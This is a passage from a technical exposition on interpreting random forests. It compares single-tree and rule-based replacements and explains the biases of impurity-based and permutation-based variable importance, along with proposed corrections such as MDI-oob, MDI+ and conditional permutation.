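| Model | Leaves | Levels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 51.2 in total | at most 3 per tree | 80.4% |
| Exact tree with the fewest levels | 567.0 | 9.3 | 80.4% |
| Exact tree with the fewest leaves | 227.1 | 11.8 | 80.4% |
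| Exact tree with the fewest levels, after pruning | 32.8 | 7.4 | 80.3% |

Before pruning, the single tree had on average four to eleven times as many leaves as the whole forest. For breast tumours, a forest with about 61 leaves became a tree with 890 leaves at best. A single tree needs the extra leaves because it has to represent explicitly the combinations that are only implicit in the forest's vote.

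Pruning removed every split that had no training cases on one side. Many of these splits concern impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, so removing them usually does no harm. But the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest, because a new case might fall into one of the removed regions. On the breast tumour data, accuracy dropped from 95.3% to 94.6%.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for ordinary forests. The forests in the experiment had at most 80 leaves, compared with 100,000 in the earlier example. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and the computing time grew exponentially with the number of variables. A faster version, which took 0.28 seconds on average, still matches the forest exactly but does not always find the smallest tree. Its trees had about 20% more leaves than the smallest possible. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023)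 warns that born-again trees can grow too large to interpret, and proposes a rebuilt tree whose tests can combine several variables.

### Keeping only the most common rules

*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019), short for "stable and interpretable rule set", extracts a short list of rules from a forest and is not meant to reproduce the forest exactly. The method first grows a forest in which each numerical variable has only about ten possible cut points, so that the same tests recur in many trees. It then turns the path to every node into a rule, keeps the rules that appear in the largest share of trees, and removes any that the others make redundant. The prediction is the average of the remaining rules' predictions.

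For passengers on the Titanic, this produced seven rules, whereas a forest prediction takes about 10,000 operations. One rule predicts a 95% chance of survival for women in first or second class and 25% for everyone else. The error, which is the probability of ranking a random survivor below a random victim, was 0.17 for the seven rules together and 0.13 for the forest.

Each rule is easy to read, but averaging them causes trouble here too. For a woman in first class who paid £50 and had no parents or children aboard, the seven rules give survival chances of 74%, 56%, 95%, 50%, 35%, 64% and 72%. The model predicts the average, 64%, even though one rule puts her in a group with a survival rate of 95%. No passenger can get a prediction above 66%. The error measure does not reveal this, because it depends only on how the model ranks passengers.

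A version for numerical outcomes gives each rule its own weight, which can reduce this problem. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, compared it with forests and pruned CART trees on eight datasets. The table shows the share of variance that each model failed to explain on five of them:

| Dataset | Number of rules | Forest | CART tree | SIRUS |
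|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 12 | 55% | 67% | 56% |
| Ozone | 11 | 25% | 36% | 32% |
| Machine (computer speed) | 9 | 13% | 39% | 29% |
| Housing | 6 | 13% | 28% | 30% |
| Abalone | 8 | 44% | 56% | 66% |

Twelve rules could replace the forest on the diabetes data, but on the housing data six rules left 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with 13% for the forest. Allowing about 50 rules reduced the unexplained variance to 20% on the housing data but barely helped with abalone. The clearest advantage of SIRUS is stability. When Bénard and colleagues trained it on overlapping parts of the same dataset, two lists shared between 58% and 96% of their rules on average, depending on the dataset.

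### Training a small model from the start

Another option is to use a different model instead of a forest. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (2022) presents FIGS, a generalisation of CART that grows several small trees at once and adds their outputs. FIGS suits outcomes to which variables contribute separately. If ten conditions each add a different amount to a score, a single tree needs 1,024 leaves to cover every combination, while a sum of ten trees needs one test in each.

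In rules for medical decisions, a version of FIGS improved specificity (the share of healthy patients a rule correctly clears) by up to 20% compared with CART, without missing more sick patients. But Bagging-FIGS, the version that competes with random forests in accuracy, averages many sums of trees, so it is hard to read for the same reason a forest is.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that forests are often unnecessary because the B that Breiman gave decision trees for prediction was a grade for CART, one algorithm for building them. An accurate small tree may exist even when CART fails to find one. When CART was published in 1984, computers could not search for the best whole tree, but Rudin reports that current programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

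Rudin limits the argument to noisy outcomes such as rearrest or loan default, where cases with the same recorded values can turn out differently. This noise reduces how much accuracy a complex model can add. In object recognition, however, the image determines the right answer, and Rudin accepts that very complex models do better.

Some of the earlier results fit this distinction. Breiman's forests barely improved on CART for diabetes but cut the errors in letter recognition by almost three quarters. In Vidal and colleagues' experiment, pruned trees with about 31 leaves for rearrest and 16 for credit risk were as accurate as the forests they came from, although those forests were small. The housing and abalone results are harder to reconcile with a general claim that small models are enough, but they concern SIRUS and CART, neither of which searches for the best whole tree.

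The accuracy lost by using a simpler model varies so much between datasets that the practical test is to train both a small model and a forest, then compare their errors on new cases. There is little reason to keep the forest if the small model does about as well. If the forest is clearly better, its users need ways to summarise each variable's influence across all its trees.

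## Importance measured by impurity reduction

The cheapest way to summarise a variable's influence across a forest uses numbers that the algorithm has already computed. Every cut reduces impurity by some amount, and impurity importance adds up these reductions for each variable. In a single tree, the importance of variable j is

importance of j = Σ (nₜ/n) × (impurity reduction at node t)

The sum covers every node t that tests variable j. Here n is the number of cases used to grow the tree and nₜ is the number that reach node t, so a cut that affects only a few cases adds little to the sum. A forest's score for a variable is the average over its trees, and software often rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The measure is also called mean decrease in impurity (MDI) or, when the impurity is the Gini index, Gini importance. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023) note in *Integrating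 Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* that MDI is scikit-learn's default importance measure for random forests.

### Credit for the two conditions

In the two-condition example, the cut on A at the root of Tree 1 reduces the variance from 1,200 to 800, so A gets credit for 400. Among the cases where A holds, the variance is still 1,600. The second node removes all of it by testing B, but only half the cases reach that node, so B gets 800. Tree 2 reverses the credit:

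| | Importance of A | Importance of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 (A at the root) | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Tree 2 (B at the root) | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Average of the two | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |

Both trees compute the same function, so the difference in importance comes entirely from the order of the tests. The lower split reduces impurity more because A and B work only in combination, and the effect of the combination is counted entirely towards whichever variable is tested second. In the extreme case, parity, the root variable has an importance of zero and the other variable has the full 1,600.

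In *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, Scornet (2020) proves a similar result for an outcome proportional to the product of two variables, both spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus noise. CART could start with either variable, and the one it splits second gets the higher score. Switching the order changes a variable's importance by about 8% of the variance the two variables explain. When variables interact this way, a forest therefore needs many different trees to produce a sensible score, even if a single tree would predict well enough.

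### What the scores add up to

The importance scores in a tree add up to the variance at the root minus the variance that remains in the leaves. As Scornet points out, dividing this sum by the variance at the root gives R², the share of variance the tree explains. Impurity importance therefore splits R² among the variables, as LMG and Pratt's measure do for linear regression.

If the variables are independent and their effects add up, there is only one natural way to divide the explained variance. Scornet proves that the scores approach this division as the data grow, provided the trees are deep but still have many cases in each leaf. For the spending model with independent variables, the scores would approach 3,600 for age and 25,600 for income, the squares of the standardised coefficients.

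This guarantee no longer holds when variables are correlated. In one of Scornet's examples, x₁ and x₂ have identical effects on the outcome and a correlation of 0.75. The theory determines the sum of their importance scores, but each variable's share depends on the tree. x₁ gets 93% of the total in one possible tree and 7% in another.

A tree with one case in each leaf has an R² of 1 on its training data, so its importance scores add up to the whole variance, including the noise. If the variables explain a variance of 100 and noise adds 300, three quarters of the total importance comes from noise but is still attributed to the variables. Scornet warns that people should never take impurity importance from fully grown trees, yet Breiman's method and scikit-learn's default settings produce such trees.

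### Why useless variables get high scores

The noise affects some variables more than others. Strobl and colleagues showed this with 1,000 simulated datasets of 120 cases each. The outcome was a coin toss, unrelated to any of the five variables. One variable was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. All five should have scored about the same, but impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous variable and those with many categories. Counting how often the forest used each variable gave a weaker bias of the same kind.

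In a second simulation, the variable with two categories did affect the outcome. At the strongest setting, the chance of a "yes" was 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Impurity importance still did not identify this variable as important, and the variable's average score was only slightly higher than when it had no effect.

Strobl and colleagues also tested permutation importance, the rise in error when someone shuffles a variable's values. For useless variables this score was close to zero on average, however many categories they had. But it varied much more from one dataset to the next for variables with many categories, so in a single analysis a useless variable with 20 categories could still come first. The table shows how often permutation importance ranked the informative variable first, in standard forests and in forests that used the remedy Strobl and colleagues propose:

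| Chance of "yes" in the two categories | Standard forest | Forest with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

For the weakest effect, the standard forest did no better than picking one of the five variables at random, which would succeed 20% of the time.

Strobl and colleagues trace the bias to two causes. The main one is CART's preference for variables that offer many possible cuts, including continuous variables and those with many categories. When CART splits on such a variable only because the cut fits the noise, the reduction in impurity is still added to the variable's importance.

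The other cause is the bootstrap, which leaves out some cases and repeats others, exaggerating associations that arose by chance. Strobl and colleagues demonstrated this with a standard test of association between each categorical variable and the random outcome. In the original data, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no association. In bootstrap samples, they shifted towards 0, especially for variables with many categories, where each category contains only a few cases. More data would not help, because the bootstrap sample grows along with the dataset.

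The remedy deals with both causes. The program cforest selects the variable for each split with a test of association that allows for the number of categories, and it grows each tree from a random 63.2% of the cases, drawn without replacement. With these changes, the number of categories in a useless variable had almost no effect on how often the forest used it or how much its permutation importance varied. The forests also predicted better. At the strongest setting, they misclassified 34% of new cases, compared with 40% for standard forests, and even a perfect model would misclassify 30%. However, cforest replaces impurity importance rather than repairing it, since it does not use the Gini index. It also took about 5 seconds on a dataset of 876 cases, compared with 0.2 seconds for a standard forest.

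Impurity importance can be biased even when all variables have the same number of categories. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) simulated useless genetic markers that differed only in how common their rarer variant was, from 5% to 50%. Impurity importance rose steadily with the frequency of the variant. Strobl and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that there is no problem if all variables are continuous or all have the same number of categories.

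Agarwal and colleagues calculate this bias for a simple case, a tree whose splits were fixed before anyone saw the outcomes. In such a tree, each split on a variable adds σ²/n to that variable's score on average, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of cases. With 100 cases and a noise variance of 400, a useless variable gets an average of 8 points if the tree splits on it twice and 100 points if it does so 25 times. The bias should be worse in real trees, because the algorithm looks for splits that fit the training data, including its noise.

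Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, prove a limit for trees that choose their own cuts. If the useless variables are independent of the useful ones, their expected total importance is at most

C × d × log(np)/m

where d is the maximum depth, p the number of variables, m the minimum number of cases in a leaf and C a constant. Large leaves therefore help a lot, while adding more variables does only a little harm. In a simulation with 200 cases, the scores of useless variables fell sharply as the minimum leaf size rose from 1 to 50.

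Li and colleagues suggest growing shallow trees or counting only the upper levels of deep ones. But when variables interact, this may miss much of their real importance, because it leaves out the lower splits. In Tree 1, counting only the root would give B a score of zero.

### What the score measures in ideal conditions

Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, worked out what impurity importance would measure without these problems. Their "totally randomised" trees do not look for good splits. At each node, the algorithm picks at random one of the variables it has not yet used on that path and makes a separate branch for each of its values. It continues until it has used every variable. With infinitely many such trees and unlimited data, the importance of a variable X for an outcome Y is

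importance of X = Σₖ 1/[C(p, k) × (p − k)] × Σ_B I(X; Y | B)

Here p is the number of variables, k runs from 0 to p − 1, and C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of p. The inner sum covers every set B of k variables other than X. I(X; Y | B) is the conditional mutual information, or how much learning X reduces the entropy of the outcome Y once the variables in B are known.

With two variables, the formula is just an average of two situations:

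importance of A = ½ I(A; Y) + ½ I(A; Y | B)

In the two-condition example, learning A provides 0.31 bits of information about the score if B is unknown and 0.50 bits on average if B is known. The importance of A is the average of the two, 0.41 bits, and B has the same importance. Together they add up to 0.81 bits, the entropy of the score. The result also holds for variance, where the average of 400 and 800 is 600, as in the table of the two trees. LMG averages over orders in the same way, and *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) examines when these importances are Shapley values.

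Louppe and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the total information that the variables contain about the outcome. A variable scores zero only if it is irrelevant, meaning that it adds no information whichever other variables are known. Adding irrelevant variables leaves the other scores unchanged. The scores also work for parity, where each variable gets 800 on average because it comes second in half of the trees.

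Ordinary forests break these conditions in several ways. Most importantly, they compare several variables at each node and keep the best, so one variable can mask another. In an example from Louppe and colleagues, x₁ determines the outcome and x₂ is a slightly noisy copy of it. Totally randomised trees give the two almost equal scores, but x₂ gets zero if the algorithm always compares both. An irrelevant variable can also change the score of a relevant one. If an irrelevant third variable is added and the algorithm still compares only two at each node, x₁ is not a candidate at the root in a third of the trees. The algorithm splits on x₂ there instead, and x₂ ends up with about a third of the total importance.

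Comparing variables can even reverse a ranking. Suppose that in the two-condition example A still holds in half of all cases, but B holds in 60%, independently of A. The variance of the score is now 1,344:

| | Importance of A | Importance of B |
|---|---|---|
| A at the root | 576 | 768 |
| B at the root | 960 | 384 |
| Average over both orders | 768 | 576 |

Averaged over both orders, A is more important than B. It is also the better first cut, with a reduction of 576 compared with 384 for B. With plenty of data, a forest that compares both variables at every node would therefore put A at the root of nearly every tree. Because of that placement, impurity importance would rank B first.

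Louppe and colleagues measured how much such comparisons matter in a classic problem, recognising the digits 0 to 9 on a seven-segment display. Each segment is a variable that is either on or off. They grew 10,000 trees in each condition:

| Segment | One random variable per node | Best of all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Upper left | 0.583 | 0.799 |
| Middle | 0.543 | 0.412 |
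| Upper right | 0.532 | 0.475 |
| Top | 0.414 | 0.306 |
| Bottom | 0.368 | 0.372 |
| Lower right | 0.221 | 0.120 |

The scores in each column add up to about 3.32 bits, the information needed to identify one of ten digits. When the algorithm compared all seven segments, the two strongest scored higher, most of the others scored lower, and two pairs of adjacent segments in the ranking swapped places.

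The other conditions fail too. Standard trees have only two branches at each node, so they can test the same variable several times on one path. A variable's score may therefore depend on how many values it has. The theory covers categorical variables but not continuous ones. Real datasets are also finite, which is why the useless variables in the simulations by Strobl and colleagues got positive scores.

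Louppe and colleagues recommend totally randomised trees only for very large datasets. Limited data are not enough to estimate the information in every combination of variables, so they consider it sensible to concentrate on the most promising ones, even if this biases the scores.

### Scoring the splits on new cases

Instead of changing the trees, Li and colleagues change how the score uses the data. They start from another way of writing impurity importance. As a case moves down a tree, the average outcome changes at every test. Let dᵢ be the sum of these changes for case i at the tests of one variable. The importance of that variable is then

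(1/n) Σ dᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ is the outcome of case i. Tree 1 shows that this gives the same result. The average score is 20 at the root, 40 if A holds and 80 if B holds as well. When both conditions hold, the change is therefore 20 for A and 40 for B. Only these cases, a quarter of the total, have a score other than 0, so the importance of A is ¼ × 20 × 80 = 400 and that of B is ¼ × 40 × 80 = 800.

Because the changes average to zero, the formula is a covariance between the changes and the outcomes. It also shows a weakness of impurity importance, which calculates the changes from the training data and checks them against the same data. *Local MDI+* (2025), which develops scores for single predictions, calls this "data snooping". Li and colleagues instead check the changes against the out-of-bag cases, and name the result MDI-oob.

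Recalculating the impurity reductions with out-of-bag cases does not work. Suppose a useless cut gave average outcomes of 0 on the left and 80 on the right in the training data, and two out-of-bag cases reach the node, one on each side. The recalculated reduction is 1,600 if their outcomes are 0 and 80, and it is still 1,600 if they are 80 and 0, although the cut then gets both cases wrong. The covariance between the training averages and the out-of-bag outcomes is 1,600 in the first case but −1,600 in the second, so for a useless cut the positive and negative values cancel out on average.

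Li and colleagues tested the measures on 1,000 simulated cases with 50 variables, five of them relevant. The relevant variables had 2 to 11 values and the others had up to 51, which made the task as hard as possible for impurity importance. A second test used real genomic measurements with simulated outcomes. The table shows the probability that a relevant variable ranked above an irrelevant one when the outcome was a category. Random ranking would give 0.50.

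| Measure | Simulated data, deep trees | Simulated data, shallow trees | Genomic data, deep trees | Genomic data, shallow trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Impurity recalculated out of bag | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| cforest | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

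With deep trees and simulated data, impurity importance did much worse than random because it systematically gave the useless variables higher scores. Permutation importance also did poorly, because the forests were not very accurate to begin with and shuffling a relevant variable could lower their accuracy only slightly. Li and colleagues report that permutation importance improved when they made the signal stronger.

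### Subtracting the score of a shuffled copy

Nembrini and colleagues estimate the bias in each variable's importance and subtract it. Their method builds on an earlier one by Marco Sandri and Paola Zuccolotto, who added a shuffled copy of every variable to the data. A copy has the same categories and frequencies as the original but no connection with the outcome, so any importance it gets must be bias. For example, if a variable with 20 categories scores 50 and its copy scores 48, the corrected score is 2. If a variable with two categories scores 10 and its copy scores 3, the corrected score is 7, so it now ranks above the first variable.

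Sandri and Zuccolotto repeated this with up to 300 forests, which is impractical for large datasets. Nembrini and colleagues need only one forest. Their program shuffles the case numbers once. At each node, it draws candidates from both the original variables and the copies. It adds the impurity reduction to a variable's score if the node splits on the original and subtracts it if the node splits on the copy.

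One test of the method used a million simulated datasets containing useless variables with 2 to 30 categories. Ordinary impurity importance rose with the number of categories, whereas the corrected scores were symmetric around zero. The corrected scores still varied somewhat more for variables with many categories, so a single analysis can produce a misleading score.

The main advantage is speed. These are the times for growing a forest of 5,000 trees and computing the scores:

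| Measure | Leukaemia data (72 patients, 7,129 genes) | Alzheimer's data (364 people, 380,157 genetic markers) |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 3.7 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Corrected impurity importance | 3.9 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Permutation importance | 46.8 seconds | 6 hours |

The correction does not seem to make the score much worse at finding important variables. When Nembrini and colleagues simulated outcomes for the Alzheimer's data, a significance test based on the corrected score detected more of the real effects than tests based on permutation. On a dataset of DNA sequences, where biologists know which positions matter, the corrected scores peaked in the right place and had a correlation of 0.995 with permutation importance.

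The forest wastes some of its splits on shuffled copies, which can make its predictions worse. Nembrini and colleagues therefore recommend growing a separate forest for prediction. The importance scores then describe a different forest from the one making the predictions, which is fine for finding relevant genes but less suitable for explaining a particular model. Nembrini and colleagues also did not test how the method handles correlated variables.

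### A tree as a linear regression on its splits

The third correction, MDI+, comes from Agarwal and colleagues and relies on a little-known fact: a decision tree is also a linear regression. Its inputs are not the original variables but the tree's splits. For Tree 1, let s₁ be 1 if A holds and −1 if it fails. Let s₂ be 1 if both conditions hold, −1 if only A holds, and 0 if A fails, since those cases never reach the second node. Least squares then gives

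score = 20 + 20s₁ + 40s₂

This equals 80 when both conditions hold, 20 + 20 − 40 = 0 when only A holds, and 20 − 20 = 0 when A fails, as in the tree. The two split variables are uncorrelated, so the variance is the sum of their separate contributions. The first contributes 20² × 1 = 400 and the second 40² × ½ = 800, which are the importance scores of A and B.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this always works. A variable's impurity importance, divided by the variance of the outcome, is the R² of a regression that uses only the splits on that variable. From this point of view, the measure has obvious faults. It uses plain least squares with one coefficient for every split, often hundreds of them, and it calculates R² on the training data. Statisticians have standard remedies for both problems, and MDI+ applies them to each tree:

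1. Add the original variable to the list of its splits, so that the regression can represent a smooth trend as well as steps.
2. Fit the regression with a penalty on large coefficients, such as ridge regression.
3. For each variable, predict every case from that variable's terms alone, with all other terms set to their averages and coefficients that do not depend on the case itself.
4. Compare these predictions with the outcomes, using R² or another measure that suits the data.

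In simulations based on four real datasets, MDI+ separated relevant from irrelevant variables better than ordinary impurity importance, MDI-oob, permutation importance and a method based on Shapley values. It often scored more than 10% higher than the next best method on the ranking measure that Li and colleagues used. Its advantage was greatest when the data were noisy.

MDI+ also did better with correlated variables. In one simulation, 50 of 100 variables were correlated with each other, and six of these affected the outcome. When the signal was weak and the correlation high, ordinary impurity importance ranked the independent variables, which had no effect on the outcome, above the six that did. Correlated variables can replace one another in splits, so each is used less often. The independent variables aren't replaced in this way, so their scores accumulate more noise. MDI+, MDI-oob and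 permutation importance all ranked the six relevant variables highest.

Scornet found instead that CART tends to favour positively correlated variables, but under different conditions. In Scornet's example, the data are unlimited and both correlated variables affect the outcome in the same direction, so they reinforce each other. In the simulation, 44 of the 50 correlated variables had no effect and there were only 250 noisy cases. Correlation can therefore raise or lower a score, and a user can't correct for it without knowing which situation applies.

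Agarwal and colleagues also used MDI+ to find genes that predict how 472 cancer cell lines respond to 24 drugs. They split the data at random 32 times and compared the ten top-ranked genes from each split. For 22 of the drugs, the MDI+ top tens contained the fewest different genes across all the splits. MDI-oob and permutation importance were much less stable than the other measures, probably because they evaluate each tree on fewer cases. MDI+ ranked every gene already known to predict a drug's effect among the top five for that drug, except MDM2. It ranked MDM2 17th, compared with 22nd for MDI-oob, 35th for ordinary impurity importance and 53rd for permutation importance.

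Stable rankings can still be wrong, and the known genes provide only a few cases to check. The inventors of MDI+ ran these comparisons themselves and call them a first step. Like the corrected score of Nembrini and colleagues, MDI+ describes a modified model, because its penalised regressions make different predictions from the original forest. Those predictions were slightly better, raising R² by an average of 4.4% for the 18 drugs whose response the forest could predict reasonably well.

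All three corrections mainly address noise, and none removes the effect of the order of the splits. The example where B holds in 60% of cases has no noise. MDI-oob would still give 576 to A and 768 to B if A were at the root of every tree, because the splits would change the average score by the same amounts in new cases.

### How people use the score

Applied researchers often present impurity importance without these qualifications. *Interpretable domain knowledge enhanced machine learning framework on axial capacity prediction* (2024), a study of how much load concrete-filled steel columns can bear, describes it as "a metric to measure the significance of features" that gives insight into their contribution to predictive performance. But the standard score measures fit to the training data, and a variable can score highly without improving predictions for new columns. The study also defines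 the score with the Gini index, which applies to categories, although the predicted load is a number.

Its description also leaves out the weighting by the number of cases at each node. In Tree 1, an unweighted score would give A 400 and B 1,600, doubling the advantage of the lower split. In a deep tree, splits that affect a handful of cases could count as much as the one at the root.

Ignoring the biases does not always lead to wrong conclusions. Strobl and colleagues reanalysed a study of how plants edit their RNA, which had ranked 43 variables by Gini importance, 41 of them with four categories and two continuous. Permutation importance gave largely the same results, with or without the new type of forest. A strong signal can outweigh the bias, but a researcher can't know whether it has without a second measure or a shuffled copy for comparison.

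Even an unbiased importance score doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the prediction. If the score in the two-condition example were 80 when A fails and B holds, A would lower that score instead of raising it, but every impurity importance would stay the same.

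## Importance measured by shuffling a variable

Impurity importance depends on how a tree arranges its splits. Permutation importance avoids this by using only the finished model's errors. To compute it, we shuffle one variable's values among the cases, leaving each case's outcome and other values unchanged. The variable's importance is the resulting rise in prediction error.

Breiman introduced the measure in the 2001 paper on random forests. It uses each tree's out-of-bag cases:

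1. Predict the out-of-bag cases of one tree and record the error.
2. Shuffle the variable's values among these cases.
3. Predict the cases again with the same tree, and subtract the old error from the new one.
4. Do this for every tree and average the differences.

For classification, *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) defines a variable's score in a tree as the share of correct predictions before the variable is shuffled minus the share after. If a tree classifies 90 of 100 out-of-bag cases correctly before the shuffle and 75 after, the variable scores 0.15 in that tree. It scores 0 in any tree that never tests it.

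Some programs also divide the average by its standard error, which shrinks as the forest grows. Using four times as many trees therefore roughly doubles the scaled score, even though the variable has not become more important. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) recommends the unscaled version, partly for this reason.

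The same idea works for any model, because it needs only predictions and known outcomes. The user measures the error on a dataset, preferably one not used in training, then shuffles one column and measures the error again. A single shuffle can give an unusually high or low result by chance, so the user repeats the process and averages the results.

Cardot, Tichenor and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy*, applied this version to a forest that predicts how strongly a crystal's X-ray emission depends on direction. To give the scores a scale, they added a column of random noise and divided every score by the noise column's score. But a noise variable has an expected importance of zero on new cases, so dividing by its score can give very unstable results. Showing the noise score next to the others would be safer.

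### The two conditions again

In the two-condition example, shuffling A changes its value in half of the cases. The change affects the score only if B holds, as it does in half of those cases. A quarter of all predictions are therefore wrong by 80, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to ¼ × 6,400 = 1,600. The calculation for B is the same. Tree 1 and Tree 2 both give 1,600 for each variable, as would any other model that computes this function.

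| Example | Impurity importance with A at the root | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions needed | A 400, B 800 | A 1,600, B 1,600 |
| Parity (exactly one condition holds) | A 0, B 1,600 | A 3,200, B 3,200 |
| Both needed, B holds in 60% of cases | A 576, B 768 | A 1,920, B 1,536 |

In the last row, permutation importance ranks A first whichever tree is used, but impurity importance ranks B first if A is at the root.

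Permutation importances are not shares of a total. In the first row they add up to 3,200, although the variance of the score is 1,200. This happens because the combined effect of A and B counts fully towards both, and because a shuffled value causes more error than a missing one. Someone who knew only B would predict 40 whenever B holds, with a mean squared error of 800. The model with a shuffled A predicts 80 or 0 in those cases, which doubles the error.

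### Two copies of one variable

Correlated variables cause more trouble. Suppose the outcome equals x₁, which has a variance of 100, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Many models then predict perfectly, but their importance scores differ:

| Model | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 200 | 0 |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 50 | 50 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 1,800 | 800 |

In a model that uses only x₁, the variable scores 200, twice its variance, because that is the average squared difference between two random values of x₁. A forest that uses both copies equally behaves like the second model, where each copy has half the weight. Halving a variable's weight divides its score by four, so each copy scores 50, half the variance. With ten copies, each would score only 2, and the quantity that determines the outcome could rank near the bottom.

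Removing either column and fitting a new model costs nothing, since the other copy contains the same information. Removing both costs the full 100.

Cardot and colleagues' two top-ranked variables are near-duplicates of this kind. Both measure how unevenly the neighbouring atoms surround a metal atom, and they differ only in whether the calculation includes the atoms' estimated charges. The version without charges scored slightly higher, which the researchers attribute to uncertainty in the charge estimates. They may be right, but the difference also depends on how the forest happened to divide its splits between the two variables. The ranking also does not show how well the forest would predict with only one of them.

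### Cases that cannot exist

Shuffling also creates combinations that never occur. In a dataset with age and work experience, it can produce a 20-year-old who has worked for 35 years. The score then depends on how the model extrapolates to cases unlike any in its training data.

In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) advise against permutation importance for this reason. In one of their examples, the outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is closely correlated with x₁ but has no effect of its own. Each leaf of a tree covers a box, so a leaf that includes an impossible combination of x₁ and x₂ must extend far along one variable to include any training cases. In some trees it extends along x₁, so predictions there depend on x₂. This makes the forest seem to depend on x₂ more than it does for real cases. Importance scores can also be too high for neural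 networks, but for a different reason. When the researchers trained 100 networks, the predictions varied much more in regions far from the data than in regions close to it, and these arbitrary fluctuations can raise the scores.

Linear regression extends the same straight line everywhere, so each variable's score is easy to calculate as twice the square of its standardised coefficient. In the town where these coefficients are 60 for age and 160 for income, the scores are 7,200 and 51,200, regardless of how strongly age and income are correlated.

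Hooker and colleagues compare three alternatives: removing the variable and refitting the model, shuffling the variable before refitting, and keeping the model but replacing the variable's values with random ones that are plausible given the other variables. For linear regression, they prove that all three depend only on the part of a variable that cannot be predicted from the other variables. If age and income have a correlation of 0.5, this part is 75% of the variance of age. Removing age and refitting then raises the squared error by 0.75 × 3,600 = 2,700, which is also what age adds to the explained variance when it enters the regression last. With a correlation of 0.9, the increase would be only 684.

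They simulated ten datasets of 200 cases in which two variables had a correlation of 0.9. Apart from random variation, the alternatives to ordinary shuffling ranked the variables in the same order for forests, neural networks and linear models, and gave the correlated pair less importance than ordinary shuffling did.

The choice can also matter with real data. In a forest that predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 variables, temperature was among the more important variables by Breiman's measure but quite unimportant when the researchers shuffled it and refitted the forest, probably because the season, the month and the other weather records contain much of the same information. Someone who used Breiman's measure to select variables might have kept temperature and dropped the year, even though the year was more useful after refitting.

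The main disadvantage of refitting is the computation it requires, since a dataset with 1,000 variables needs 1,000 additional forests. Refitting can also miss the importance of variables that can replace one another, so Hooker and colleagues suggest removing pairs of variables together, as with the two copies.

### Shuffling within groups of similar cases

Strobl and colleagues keep the same model but shuffle the variable differently. They give the example of a study in which hospitals with more surgical complications also had more deaths, but the connection disappeared when similarly ill patients were compared. Ordinary shuffling breaks the link between complications and deaths and also the link between complications and severity of illness, and breaking either one can produce a positive score. To isolate the link with deaths, one should exchange complication rates only between hospitals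 whose patients are about equally ill.

Their conditional permutation importance does this separately for each tree:

1. Choose the variables to hold roughly constant, for example all those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the variable of interest.
2. Use the tree's own cut points on these variables to divide the cases into groups.
3. Shuffle the variable of interest only within each group, and measure the rise in out-of-bag error.
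4. Average the results over all trees.

With two identical copies and sufficiently small groups, this only exchanges values that are almost equal, so both copies score close to zero.

Strobl and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated datasets in which the outcome was a weighted sum of twelve variables plus noise. The first four variables had correlations of 0.9 with one another and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were uncorrelated, with weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. Ordinary permutation importance gave the correlated variables much higher scores than the uncorrelated ones. With the conditional version, the two correlated variables with a weight of 5 scored about the same as the two uncorrelated ones with a weight of −5. The correlated variables with weights of 2 and 0 still scored too high, but by much less.

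The researchers take this as a success because variables with equal weights now have roughly equal scores. But a score that held the other variables constant would be much lower for the correlated variables. Applied to the true equation, ordinary shuffling gives 50 for every variable with a weight of 5 or −5. Perfect conditional shuffling gives 50 for the uncorrelated ones and about 7 for the correlated ones, because the other three correlated variables already predict 87% of the variance of each. The nearly equal scores suggest that the groups were too coarse. The calculation also shows that shuffling alone does not explain why ordinary importance gives correlated variables higher scores. The fitted forest contributes too, because it splits on variables that are only correlated with the useful ones.

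The conditional score is closer to what a variable adds to the others than to its weight in the equation. This fits the description in Debeer and Strobl (2020), *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, of the score as a "more partial" measure.

Conditional shuffling may change a ranking only slightly. Strobl and colleagues applied it to 310 short protein fragments, each described by 104 chemical properties, to find which properties predict whether a fragment binds to a target. One property rose from 11th to 7th place. Two properties that had ranked above it, both correlated with influential properties, swapped 8th and 9th place.

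### When extra credit is useful

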